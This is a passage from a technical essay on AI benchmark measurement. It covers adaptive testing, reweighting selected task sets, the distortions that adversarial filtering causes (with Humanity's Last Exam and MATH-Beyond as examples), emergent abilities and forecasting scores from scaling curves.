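| New problems from familiar tasks | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Problems from unfamiliar tasks | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Problems from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The full set is better throughout, but its advantage falls by half on unfamiliar benchmarks, the case that matters most to someone writing a new test. If the builder only needs a rough order of difficulty, one overall rating is mostly sufficient. The full set is more useful for checking what a candidate problem set measures. Zhou and colleagues ask that the average demand for the intended skill be at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1, and that average demands for other skills stay below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria. One test of medical calculation, for example, depended largely on finding the right details in a long text.

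Demand ratings also let a builder choose problems without a pilot. *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings on 16 of these scales to select a small part of a benchmark for testing. But ADeLe has very few good problems at level 5 and above, and OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, solved 84% of the whole collection. ADeLe therefore needs harder problems to separate the leading models of late 2026.

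### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test gives each model problems near its own level. It starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, picks the problem that gives the most information at that ability, runs the model on it, updates the estimate, and repeats.

Suppose the pool has a problem at every half unit of difficulty, all with d = 1, and that before the test the model's ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This starting assumption about ability also keeps the estimate finite if the model solves every problem. Three rounds might go as follows.

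| Round | Difficulty of the problem | Result | New estimate of ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Solved | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Solved | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.0 | Failed | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The next problem is harder after a success and easier after a failure, and the steps in difficulty shrink as evidence accumulates. At this rate, it would take nearly 100 problems to reduce the standard error to 0.20. Real tests can need fewer because the selection rule also favours problems with high discrimination.

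*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* tested the method on six language models during their initial training, using between 61 and 94 saved copies of each. The researchers ran the copies on six benchmarks and compared three procedures: the success rate on a random sample of problems, an ability estimate from a random sample, and an ability estimate from an adaptive test. The results below are for 100 problems per benchmark.

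| Measure | Success rate, random problems | Ability, random problems | Ability, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark (lower is better) | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Fluctuation from one saved copy to the next (lower is better) | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Correlation between training progress and score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Most of the improvement in predicting ranks comes from replacing the success rate with an ability estimate that depends on which problems the model solved. The reduction in fluctuation comes almost entirely from choosing problems adaptively. The adaptive test has the greatest advantage over the success rate when tests are short. With ten problems, the error in rank was 20.0 for the success rate and 10.1 for the adaptive test. With 500 problems, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3.

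The most relevant result for scaling curves comes from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday situation. Over the last 30% of one model's training, its success rate on 500 random problems fluctuated around the same level, but its ability estimate from an adaptive test of the same length kept rising. Someone who saw only the success rate would have concluded that training had stopped helping. The comparison assumes that a model really improves throughout its training, which is plausible but can't be proved from the scores alone.

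The method can also stop once an estimate is precise enough. For another model on HellaSwag, the researchers stopped when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 problems early in training and more than 80 midway through. On MMLU, an adaptive test of 100 problems had an average of 0.01 problems with wrong answer keys, compared with 0.75 in a random sample. Faulty problems tend to have low discrimination, so the rule rarely picks them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety tests.

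An adaptive test gives every model different problems, so its builder has to freeze the pool, the difficulties, the starting estimate, and the rules for choosing problems and stopping. Raw success rates don't mean much, because a well-targeted test brings almost every model close to 50%. Only the ability estimates can go on a scaling curve, so any errors in the difficulties carry over to the curve.

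### Refitting on a narrower set

A builder can check whether a conclusion depends on the mix of difficulties by repeating the analysis on parts of the set. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, did this with 1,841 children whose parents had marked, at three or more ages, which words on a checklist the child could say. Frank treated each word as a test question, used Rasch's formula for the chance that a child says it, and let ability rise with the logarithm of age. The slope of that rise, κ, measures whether learning speeds up. If κ is 1, each hour of hearing language adds the same amount of evidence. A higher value means later hours add more.

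Estimates of κ for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If half of children say a word at a given age, about 74% will say it when they are 10% older if κ = 11, compared with only 52% if κ = 1.

The checklist might have produced this result, since a wider spread of word difficulties might raise κ. To test this, Frank refitted the curve to the same children's answers on fewer words. Some refits used the middle half or quarter of the words by difficulty, which narrows the spread. Others used only the easier or harder half, which shifts it. As a control, Frank also used random halves and quarters, which remove as many words without narrowing the range. If the spread were responsible, κ should have fallen in proportion to it. Instead, κ stayed roughly the same, so the acceleration did not depend on the spread of difficulties in the checklist.

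The same check works for AI models, with training compute in place of age. The builder keeps all the models and their answers, and refits the slope of ability against the logarithm of compute on different subsets of the problems: the middle half by difficulty, the easier half, the harder half and random halves. The builder then checks whether the conclusion stays the same. Success rates will change in every case, so the comparison has to use ability.

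The unit of ability must also stay the same. Rasch's formula fixes it by giving every problem the same discrimination. If the analysis estimates each problem's discrimination, or rescales abilities to a standard deviation of 1, the slope can change just because the unit has changed. When Frank let discrimination vary from word to word, κ rose somewhat in every group, but the two sets of values were not directly comparable. The check also can't reveal a fault that all the subsets share. If every problem is multiple-choice, for instance, no subset will show how the models do on open questions.

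### From a chosen set to real work

Suppose a builder chooses 100 tasks from a company's large pool of real tasks to compare two models. To make the set informative, the builder picks tasks that the models solve about half the time. The set therefore isn't representative of the pool, and a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model would succeed at half of the company's tasks.

| Tasks | Share of the pool | Share of the chosen set | Older model's success rate | Newer model's success rate |
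|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 20% | 98% | 99% |
| Middling | 20% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 5% | 15% |

On the chosen set the older model scores 51% and the newer one 71%. To find the success rate for the whole pool, we multiply each group's success rate by its share of the pool and add the results, which gives 79% and 87%. The chosen set shows the improvement more clearly, with a gain of 20 points instead of 8, but only the reweighted figures describe the company's tasks.

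Reweighting doesn't have to reduce precision. For the older model, the 79% has a standard error of 2.6 points. A random sample of 100 tasks from the pool would have a standard error of 4.1 points, because most of its tasks would be easy ones that the model nearly always solves. But reweighting requires the builder to know how common each group is in the pool, choose tasks at random within each group, and keep at least some tasks from every group. If the builder had dropped all the easy tasks as uninformative, no weighting could correct for their absence. With an adaptive test, the builder can instead use the ability estimate to predict the chance of success on every task in the pool, and average the predictions. This relies more heavily on the fitted curves and on the assumption that a single number describes the model well.

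Reweighting can only recover the original pool, which may be unlike real work. Zhou and colleagues warn that problems people meet in practice may differ in difficulty from benchmark problems on the same subject. Their collection required objective answers that a program could mark. It left out tasks that have several valid answers or need long written ones, though many jobs consist largely of such tasks.

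A claim about real work therefore needs a separate set, drawn at random from the tasks people do at work and marked by the standards they apply there. The builder should keep the easy tasks even when models solve nearly all of them, because they are part of the job. With 400 tasks and a success rate near 79%, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to estimate how often a model succeeds, although the informative set will usually show sooner that a new model is better.

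## How filtering problems against models distorts scores

The easiest way to make a benchmark hard is adversarial filtering, which means trying every candidate problem on existing models and discarding the ones they solve. HellaSwag used a version of it in 2019, and it shaped Humanity's Last Exam, one of the best-known benchmarks of 2025 and 2026. A filtered set doesn't represent the original pool, and correcting for this is harder than reweighting groups of easy and hard tasks, because whether a problem survives depends partly on luck and partly on weaknesses specific to the models used for filtering.

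### One model, one attempt

Suppose a builder has 1,000 problems. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 problems and no chance of solving the other 500, so its expected success rate is 25%. The builder runs A once on every problem and discards the 250 or so that it solves. That leaves about 750 problems: the 500 that A can't solve and about 250 that it could have solved but happened to fail.

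A scores 0% on those 750 problems in the filtering run because the builder removed every problem it solved. If the builder runs A again, A solves about half of the 250, or 125 problems, and scores 17%, which is its real success rate on the surviving problems. The score rises even though A hasn't improved. This is regression to the mean. If we select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next result tends to be closer to the average.

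Model B also has a 50% chance on 500 problems and none on the rest, but only 250 of its 500 are among A's. The filter removes half of those 250, which leaves B with a 50% chance on 375 of the remaining 750 problems. B therefore scores 25%, 8 points more than A, although the two were equal on the original pool. The gap depends on how many problems both models can solve. B would also score 17% if it could solve exactly the same problems as A, and 33% if it could solve exactly the ones A can't.

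Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 problems have wrong answer keys. A model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the key, so nearly all 50 remain after filtering, and their share rises from 5% to 6.7%. If a harsher filter keeps only one problem in five, their share rises to almost 25%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam when leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions in more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

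Contributors first tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. When models reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to modify the question, for instance by changing the number of options.

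The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Human experts reviewed these, and Scale AI reported that 3,000 made it into the first public release. Later revisions cut the set to 2,500. Phan and colleagues give these early scores for the final set.

| Model | Used in the filter? | Share of questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
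| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

An exact-answer question could enter the exam only if all four filtering models failed it, yet none of them scored zero when run again. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers. Guessing can also raise scores, since about 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options. Blind guessing on those alone could earn up to 4.8% of the total, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that. Phan and colleagues chose not to filter again, and warned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

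They also thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reported that the best score in mid-February 2026 was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while human experts scored around 90% in their own fields. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of independent test results, later listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. So despite the low early scores, many of the questions were only a little too hard for the models of 2024.

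Newer versions of the exam have different questions. Phan and colleagues announced a rolling version, which they planned to update regularly with corrections and new questions. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. A chart that combined scores from old and new versions would mix changes in the models with changes in the questions.

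### Wrong answers in the exam

Contributors could earn money for questions that models got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key easily meets that condition. Reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and human experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and that the other 20% depended on interpretation. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse's own figure of 29%, give or take 3.7 points. FutureHouse blamed the conflicts on the incentive used to build the benchmark.

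The exam's makers found fewer problems. They audited 300 questions in each of two rounds and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. Several experts checked each question in that review, and the authors could reply. Counting every question that even one expert objected to would have raised the 18% to 25%, so much of the gap between the two audits comes from the rule for calling an answer wrong. In several cases, the other reviewers had missed a decades-old paper or basic concept that one reviewer knew and that confirmed the answer.

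Filtering could produce error rates this high even if contributors were quite careful. If 3% of 70,000 candidate questions had wrong answer keys and all of them passed the filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that remained, or 16%. This is only an illustration, because some of the 70,000 attempts may have been revisions of the same question, experts then removed most of the 13,000, and an expert's disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. To measure the filter's contribution, auditors would also have to check a sample of the discarded questions.

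### Unfairness to the filtering model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made this kind of before-and-after comparison in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 language models in turn. Two of the datasets test whether one sentence follows from another, and two test common sense.

Their method, AFLite, trains a model on a small part of the task's data and feeds its internal representations of the examples to many simple classifiers. It discards the examples that enough of these classifiers get right, then repeats the process with what remains. The researchers also trained full versions of the same 18 models and tested them on every filtered set. Since the filter combined many classifiers and the tested versions were trained separately, one lucky or unlucky run can't explain the results.

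Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. When a test was filtered against a model, that model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The weakest models could not fall because they were already at the bottom. Model A fell in the same way in the example, but here the cause was a weakness shared by separately trained versions of the same model.

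The rest of the ranking also changed with the choice of filter. On the sentence datasets, strong filters left all the scores between about 35% and 45%, where a few answers can move a model several places, so some of the reshuffling was noise. On the common-sense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Human annotators had also disagreed more about the examples that survived, especially under stronger filters. Some of these examples may have been mislabelled and others ambiguous, but a simple accuracy score counts only one answer to each as right.

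These models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The early scores on Humanity's Last Exam are less clear. The top two models weren't used to filter the questions, but they answered only the text questions. Grok 2, which also wasn't used for filtering, scored lower than three of the four models that were.

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard for an early version of the exam, offers a closer comparison. On it, o1-mini, which had helped filter the text questions, scored 4.05%, while Llama 3.2 90B, which had not, scored 5.53%. Their 95% intervals overlap, but the 1.5-point gap exceeds its margin of error, which is about 1.2 points if we treat the two errors as independent. We would expect a gap in this direction if the filter was unfair to o1-mini. However, this is one pair picked from two dozen models, and Llama may have better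 factual recall. A proper test would filter the same candidate questions with different sets of models and compare the rankings, as Phang and colleagues did.

### Level, ranking and speed

Filtering lowers scores even if it doesn't change the ranking of models, and it can make progress look faster. To separate these effects from unfairness to particular models, suppose all models lie on a single scale of ability and share no peculiar weaknesses. A pool has 1,000 problems, 250 at each of the difficulties −3, −1, 1 and 3. A model with ability 0 attempts each problem once, and the builder keeps the 500 or so that it fails. Rasch's formula then gives these success rates.

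| Model and run | All 1,000 problems | The 500 that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 0, filtering run | 50% | 0% |
| Ability 0, fresh run | 50% | 24% |
| Ability 2 | 74% | 55% |
| Ability 4 | 92% | 85% |

The ranking is correct in both columns, but from ability 0 to ability 4 the score rises by 42 points on the full pool and by 61 on the filtered one. If a chart starts from the filtering run, the rise is 85 points, and 24 of those are the difference between two runs of the same model.

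Anyone who repeated the test would find the same steeper rise, from 24% to 85%. The problems left after filtering are harder on average, so they leave more room for improvement. It would be a mistake to compare the slope with that of an older, unfiltered benchmark and conclude that AI progress had sped up.

Ability estimates largely avoid this. If the builder has estimated the problems' difficulties from other models' results, new runs give abilities of about 0, 2 and 4 on either set. The calculation must exclude the filtering run, because a model that fails every problem has no finite ability estimate. Ability estimates can't correct the unfairness to model A, though, because a single number can't represent weaknesses that one model has and another lacks.

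The first points on a chart of Humanity's Last Exam include scores from models used to filter its questions, which makes the start of the curve hard to interpret. The rise from 48.4% to 55.5% doesn't have this problem, because both scores belong to later models. But that 7-point gain is weak evidence of how much a model would improve on questions that experts wrote without trying to defeat AI.

### MATH-Beyond

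Giving models more attempts makes a problem less likely to survive filtering by luck. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) went much further, giving each model 1,024 attempts per problem. They wanted to find out whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, so they needed problems that the original model practically never solves.

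They started with 53,682 competition-style mathematics problems from two public collections. Removing multiple-choice questions, problems that referred to pictures and problems whose answers a program might misread left 34,515. They then took a random sample of the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model failed to solve in 16 attempts. To guard against wrong answer keys, they kept only problems for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two much stronger models, reproduced the official answer, with two attempts each. After a check for overlap with standard benchmarks, 184 problems remained.

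Finally, 21 open models with up to about 8 billion parameters made 1,024 attempts each, which helped push the project's total computing time above 20,000 GPU hours. The full benchmark consists of the 181 problems that at least one model failed. It includes 41 problems that all 11 base models failed. Researchers commonly use these base models as starting points for further training. The benchmark also lists the problems each base model failed, so a further-trained version can be compared with its starting point.

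| Further-trained model | Training method | Problems its base model had failed | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitating a stronger model's reasoning | 112 | 66 (59%) |
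| Qwen3-8B | Imitating a stronger model's reasoning | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues count every one of these solutions as an expansion of what the base model could do. But even with 1,024 attempts, regression to the mean still affects problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts and a 64% chance of solving the problem at least once in a fresh 1,024. If 20 of the candidates were like this for some base model, about 7 would remain after filtering, and the unchanged model would solve 4 or 5 of those on a rerun, almost as many as DeepScaleR solved.

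The smallest gains in the table could therefore be partly luck, but the gains of 59% and 66% are far too large for luck to explain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users to measure the base model's pass@1,024 again before training it. They expect a result near zero. If the model scores higher, the excess shows how much of a later gain is regression to the mean.

The surviving problems don't seem especially hard for people. GPT-5 rated their difficulty for humans on a ten-point scale, giving the full set a median of 4 and none of the 41 hardest more than 6.5. This is consistent with the view that filtering finds problems that are hard for a particular group of models, but not necessarily for other models or people.

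### Selecting by success

The check with o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini filters in the opposite direction, keeping only problems that at least one of these strong models got right. It removes most wrong answer keys, but it also removes any problem that was too hard for both models and inflates both models' scores. If the builder in the first example had kept only the 250 problems that model A solved, A would have scored 100% on the filtering run and 50% on a rerun. Publishing only the research problems that an AI has solved is an extreme form of the same selection.

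Builders often apply this filter with people, keeping only tasks that a human tester completed. This ensures that every task is possible, but it distorts comparisons between people and AI. Suppose a tester has a 90% chance of completing each of 100 routine tasks and a 20% chance of completing each of 100 difficult ones. A model solves 60% of the routine tasks and 40% of the difficult ones. One person tries each task, and the builder keeps the roughly 110 tasks that these testers complete.

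| | All 200 tasks | The 110 that a person completed |
|---|---|---|
| People, selection run | 55% | 100% |
| People, new testers | 55% | 77% |
| Model | 50% | 56% |

On the full set, people lead by 5 points. On the chosen tasks, they lead by 21 points with new testers, and by 44 if the builder reports the selection run as the human score. Filtering has removed most of the tasks that people find difficult, which were the ones where the model did better than people. The score can also approach 100% even though the test excludes many tasks that neither people nor models could do. If the builder measures difficulty by completion time, the long tasks that survive will tend to be the easier ones, so a model will seem able to handle longer work than it can.

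Another kind of filtering is common in forecasting, where a developer who wants to predict a large model's score from experiments on small ones may keep only the tasks on which small models already improve smoothly. This removes the tasks that small models can't yet do at all, some of which might improve suddenly at larger scale while others might never improve. The resulting curve describes only the tasks that were kept, and because these are easier, it will also reach its ceiling sooner.

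Random noise can also affect which tasks are kept. If three small models have the same true success rate on a task, noise will still put their scores in rising order one time in six. Suppose that scores on 40 of 100 tasks really improve with model size and scores on the other 60 don't. A developer who keeps every task with rising scores will keep about 50, including about 10 flat tasks whose scores rose by chance. The average score on those 50 will then rise less at the next model size than the trend across the small models would predict. The developer can check for this by choosing the tasks with one set of small models and fitting the curve with another.

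### Keeping the benefits of a filter

The main argument for filtering is that it efficiently finds problems on which models can still improve. In the example with a single scale of ability, the filter discarded half the problems but kept 77% of the information about a model with ability 2 and 89% of the information about one with ability 4. Filtering also leaves fewer problems for experts to check, and their time is expensive. Humanity's Last Exam sent reviewers 13,000 questions out of more than 70,000 attempts, and the resulting benchmark separated leading models for well over a year.

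Filtering with several models and giving each several attempts are the obvious improvements, but they have side effects. The table uses the first example again, with 50 wrong answer keys among the problems that neither A nor B can solve. Model C is new and took no part in the filtering. It can solve half the problems in every group, each with a 50% chance.

| Filter | Problems left | Model A, fresh run | Model B, fresh run | Model C | Wrong keys |
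|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| A, one attempt | 750 | 17% | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| A, five attempts | 516 | 1.5% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| A and B, one attempt each | 563 | 17% | 17% | 25% | 9% |
| A and B, five attempts each | 266 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 25% | 19% |

Filtering on repeated attempts brings A's score on a fresh run close to its zero on the filtering run, which makes the score more stable but widens the gap between A and an equally able newcomer. Adding B to the filter makes the test fair between A and B, but doesn't make the comparison with C any fairer. Every stricter filter also raises the share of problems with wrong answer keys. In practice, models share many weaknesses, so C would lose some of its advantage, particularly if the filtering models came from several developers. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a diverse set of models for this reason,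 though they note that this would cost more and still leave too many disputed examples.

As with pilot models, it is safest to leave the filtering models out of the ranking. If they have to appear, the builder should run them again, label them as filtering models and never plot scores from the filtering run. The builder should also have experts check more of the answers to the surviving problems when the filter is harsher, because an error rate measured before filtering will be too low for those problems.

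A benchmark's builder can publish the discard rate without extra testing. When one model makes one attempt at each problem, the share of problems discarded is its success rate on the original pool, 25% for model A. With several models, the builder should publish how many problems each one solved. The builder can also keep a random sample of the discarded problems, test later models on it, and weight the results to get their success rates on the original pool. For example, a model that solves 40% of the surviving three quarters and 90% of the discarded quarter would have a rate of 52.5%. Humanity's Last Exam reports 70,000 attempts and 13,000 survivors, which shows how severe the filter was, but these totals aren't enough to convert a score of 55.5% into a success rate on the questions that experts first wrote.

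## Fitting curves of score against training compute

The mix of problem difficulties in a benchmark shapes its scaling curve, and filtering makes the curve steeper by changing that mix. A benchmark's curve is the average of its problems' curves, so its slope is the average of their slopes. Each problem adds to the slope mainly when a model's ability is near the problem's difficulty. For example, the success rate on a problem with a discrimination of 2 rises from 5% to 95% over about three units of ability and changes little outside that range.

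The slope at any ability level therefore reflects how many problems have a difficulty near that level. If each unit of difficulty contains one-eighth of the problems, the score rises by about 12.5 points per unit of ability.

Suppose a developer trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and ability rises by two units each time. The table gives their scores on three benchmarks, all with a discrimination of 2.

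| Training compute | Ability | All problems at difficulty 0 | Problems spread evenly from −4 to 4 | Half the problems at −4, half at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0% | 4% | 25% |
| 10 | −2 | 2% | 25% | 49% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 98% | 75% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 100% | 96% | 75% |

The same progress looks like a jump on the first benchmark, a straight line on the second and a plateau on the third. Someone who saw only the third benchmark might stop training larger models after the fourth model, even though ability rose equally at every step. Plotting the easy and hard halves of that benchmark separately would reveal the problem, because the easy half goes from 50% to 98% and then stays at 100%, while the hard half stays near zero until the last model reaches 50%.

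Real benchmarks also combine very different curves for individual questions into a smooth average. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) plots a small Llama model's accuracy on single mathematics questions against the number of answers it generates to choose from. The curves are spread from 0 to 1, but their average rises smoothly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* notes that when OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results from much smaller models, the overall trend was smooth, but larger models did worse on some problems.

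### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It argues that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. If so, a developer could train a model with a dangerous ability without warning from earlier models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the correct token. If an answer has n tokens and each is correct independently with probability p, the whole answer is correct with probability pⁿ. As p rises gradually, pⁿ can stay near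 zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

The table shows what happens if each digit of a sum is one token and the loss halves at each step in model size. The last column is for a test with equal numbers of one-, two-, three-, four- and five-digit answers.

| Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Average number of wrong digits out of five | Five-digit answers fully right | Mixed answers fully right |
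|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% | 75% |

On a test of 100 five-digit answers, the first model would almost certainly get none right and the second about 2, so the ability would seem to appear at the third model. The number of wrong digits, however, falls steadily from the first model onward.

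This is partly an argument about difficulty. Requiring every digit to be right makes a sum harder, and in a test with only five-digit answers, the problems are all about equally hard, like those in the first benchmark above. The mixed test is also marked all-or-nothing, but its score rises noticeably from the first step because some of its problems are easier.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, scores improved gradually instead of jumping. When they kept the original marking but used more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% occurred under two marking rules, exact matching and multiple-choice grading.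 This is some evidence that the marking rules produce the jumps, but it would be weaker if most of the tasks use those rules anyway.

Smoother measures can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. With four options, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second looks much better, though neither has learned anything about the questions. The paper also reports that some jumps remain under continuous measures, and links them to the point where a model's loss falls below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that performance on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic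 script, stays discontinuous after a change of metric.

A jump in the score can matter even when the underlying change is gradual. Someone who needs a correct total can't use an answer with four right digits out of five. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that better measurement could have made many jumps less surprising, but the models' usefulness may still have changed quickly.

### Easy and hard questions moving in opposite directions

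*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) offers another explanation based on difficulty. Wu and Lo ran 56 language models on six multiple-choice tasks on which scores stay flat and then jump. For each task, they sorted the questions by how much probability the models below the jump gave to the right option, then plotted the easy and hard questions separately.

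As compute increased, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy questions rose, fell and rose again. At first the two trends roughly cancelled out, which kept the overall score flat. The score jumped when performance on the easy questions started rising again and both groups were improving.

A somewhat better model can do worse on a hard question. One such question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave 29% probability to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but still overlooks the negation will do worse on this question than one that guesses.

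This plateau differs from the one on the split benchmark, where no model got worse at any problem and the score was flat because there were no problems of medium difficulty. An average of rising curves can't fall, so if a benchmark score drops with compute by more than noise can explain, performance on some of its problems must have got worse.

Some of Wu and Lo's pattern may come from the sorting, because they rated the questions' difficulty with many of the same models whose curves they plotted. Small models mostly guess on these tasks, so a question could count as easy because they happened to favour the right option. Because of regression to the mean, larger models that weren't used in the sorting would then tend to do worse on that question. Using different models for the sorting and the plotting would show how much of the pattern is real.

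Wu and Lo also used the pattern to forecast the jump. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the jump. They then averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU this predicted the rise, while an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the overall score did not. However, they chose which models to leave out by locating the jump by eye after seeing all the results.

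### Jumps that difficulty does not explain

A jump in the score on a single problem can't come from a mix of difficulties. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such jumps in Pythia, a family of small open models with many saved copies from each training run. The study covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size that differ only in their random starting values. In one task, the model sees the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9.

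The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of a run, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of the jump varied between runs. All the runs with 160 million or more parameters learned the task, but some of the smallest models never did. The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it recovered most of the improvement. Because the researchers tested one problem and measured a probability, the jump can't be explained by many problems having similar difficulty or by all-or-nothing marking.

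A benchmark curve can be smooth even when individual problems jump like this. If each of 100 problems goes from 0% to 100% at a different point in training, the score rises one point at a time. The average jumps only if many problems change together, because they are similarly difficult or all depend on the same skill.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a shared skill of this kind in MMLU, where a model's knowledge counts only if it answers in the multiple-choice format. They made 80 versions of a model with half a billion parameters, each with its last layers replaced by different random values, and trained each version further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When 5% of the training data came from MMLU, most versions scored near zero because they hadn't learned the format. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and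 one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing rate or better. The two groups at 10% were still visible when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. If outcomes fall into two groups, the curve may jump just because one run failed and the next, slightly larger one succeeded. Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment on adding long numbers, with hundreds of runs, and found that the most common score jumped at a certain model size while the average rose more gradually. Repeating the runs would reveal this, but developers can rarely afford to repeat them with large models.

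### Forecasting the score of a larger model

Developers fit scaling curves mainly to predict how well a large model will do before they pay to train it. The usual procedure has two steps. The developer first fits the loss L of several small models to their training compute C, and then fits their scores to their losses:

L = αC^(−β) + γ

score = c + a / (1 + exp(−b(L − l₀)))

Here γ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The second formula is an S-shaped curve with floor c and ceiling a + c, and b is negative because a lower loss means a higher score. To make a forecast, the developer puts the large model's compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

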